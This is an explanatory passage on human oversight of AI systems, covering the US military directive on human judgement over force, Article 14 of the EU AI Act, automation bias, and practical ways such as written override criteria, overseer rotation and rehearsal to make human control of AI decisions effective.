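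The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it gives no figure for how doubtful an operator should be before stopping one. Anyone applying the policy should check for later amendments, since US military use of AI is changing quickly. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a department rapidly expanding its use of AI across increasing levels of autonomy.

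An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) found wide agreement that people must control unmanned weapons and military command systems, but much less agreement on how. In July, DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argued for "meaningful human control", but someone must still decide when a person should exercise that control.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

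These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system but does not specify when they should. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, complain more generally that the Act gives companies limited practical guidance. A single legal threshold for overriding would work badly because the harm from accepting an error and from rejecting an insight varies too much between uses. It makes more sense for each organisation to set its own threshold.

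*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. A company using AI to screen job applicants could write its criteria before anyone sees a disputed result. It might interview any applicant whom the system rejects but a recruiter rates highly, since an interview doesn't commit it to hiring the applicant. Some interviews would be wasted because the system was right.

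An override is useful only if the person has the time and knowledge to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

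They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and warn that people lose skills when a machine does most of the work. Their remedies include planning pauses that make people think, rotating overseers before they tire, and giving them work that maintains their skills. Pauses would not help someone operating a missile defence, but practice and rotation would. An operator who has rehearsed the conditions for taking over has a better chance of recognising them in four seconds.
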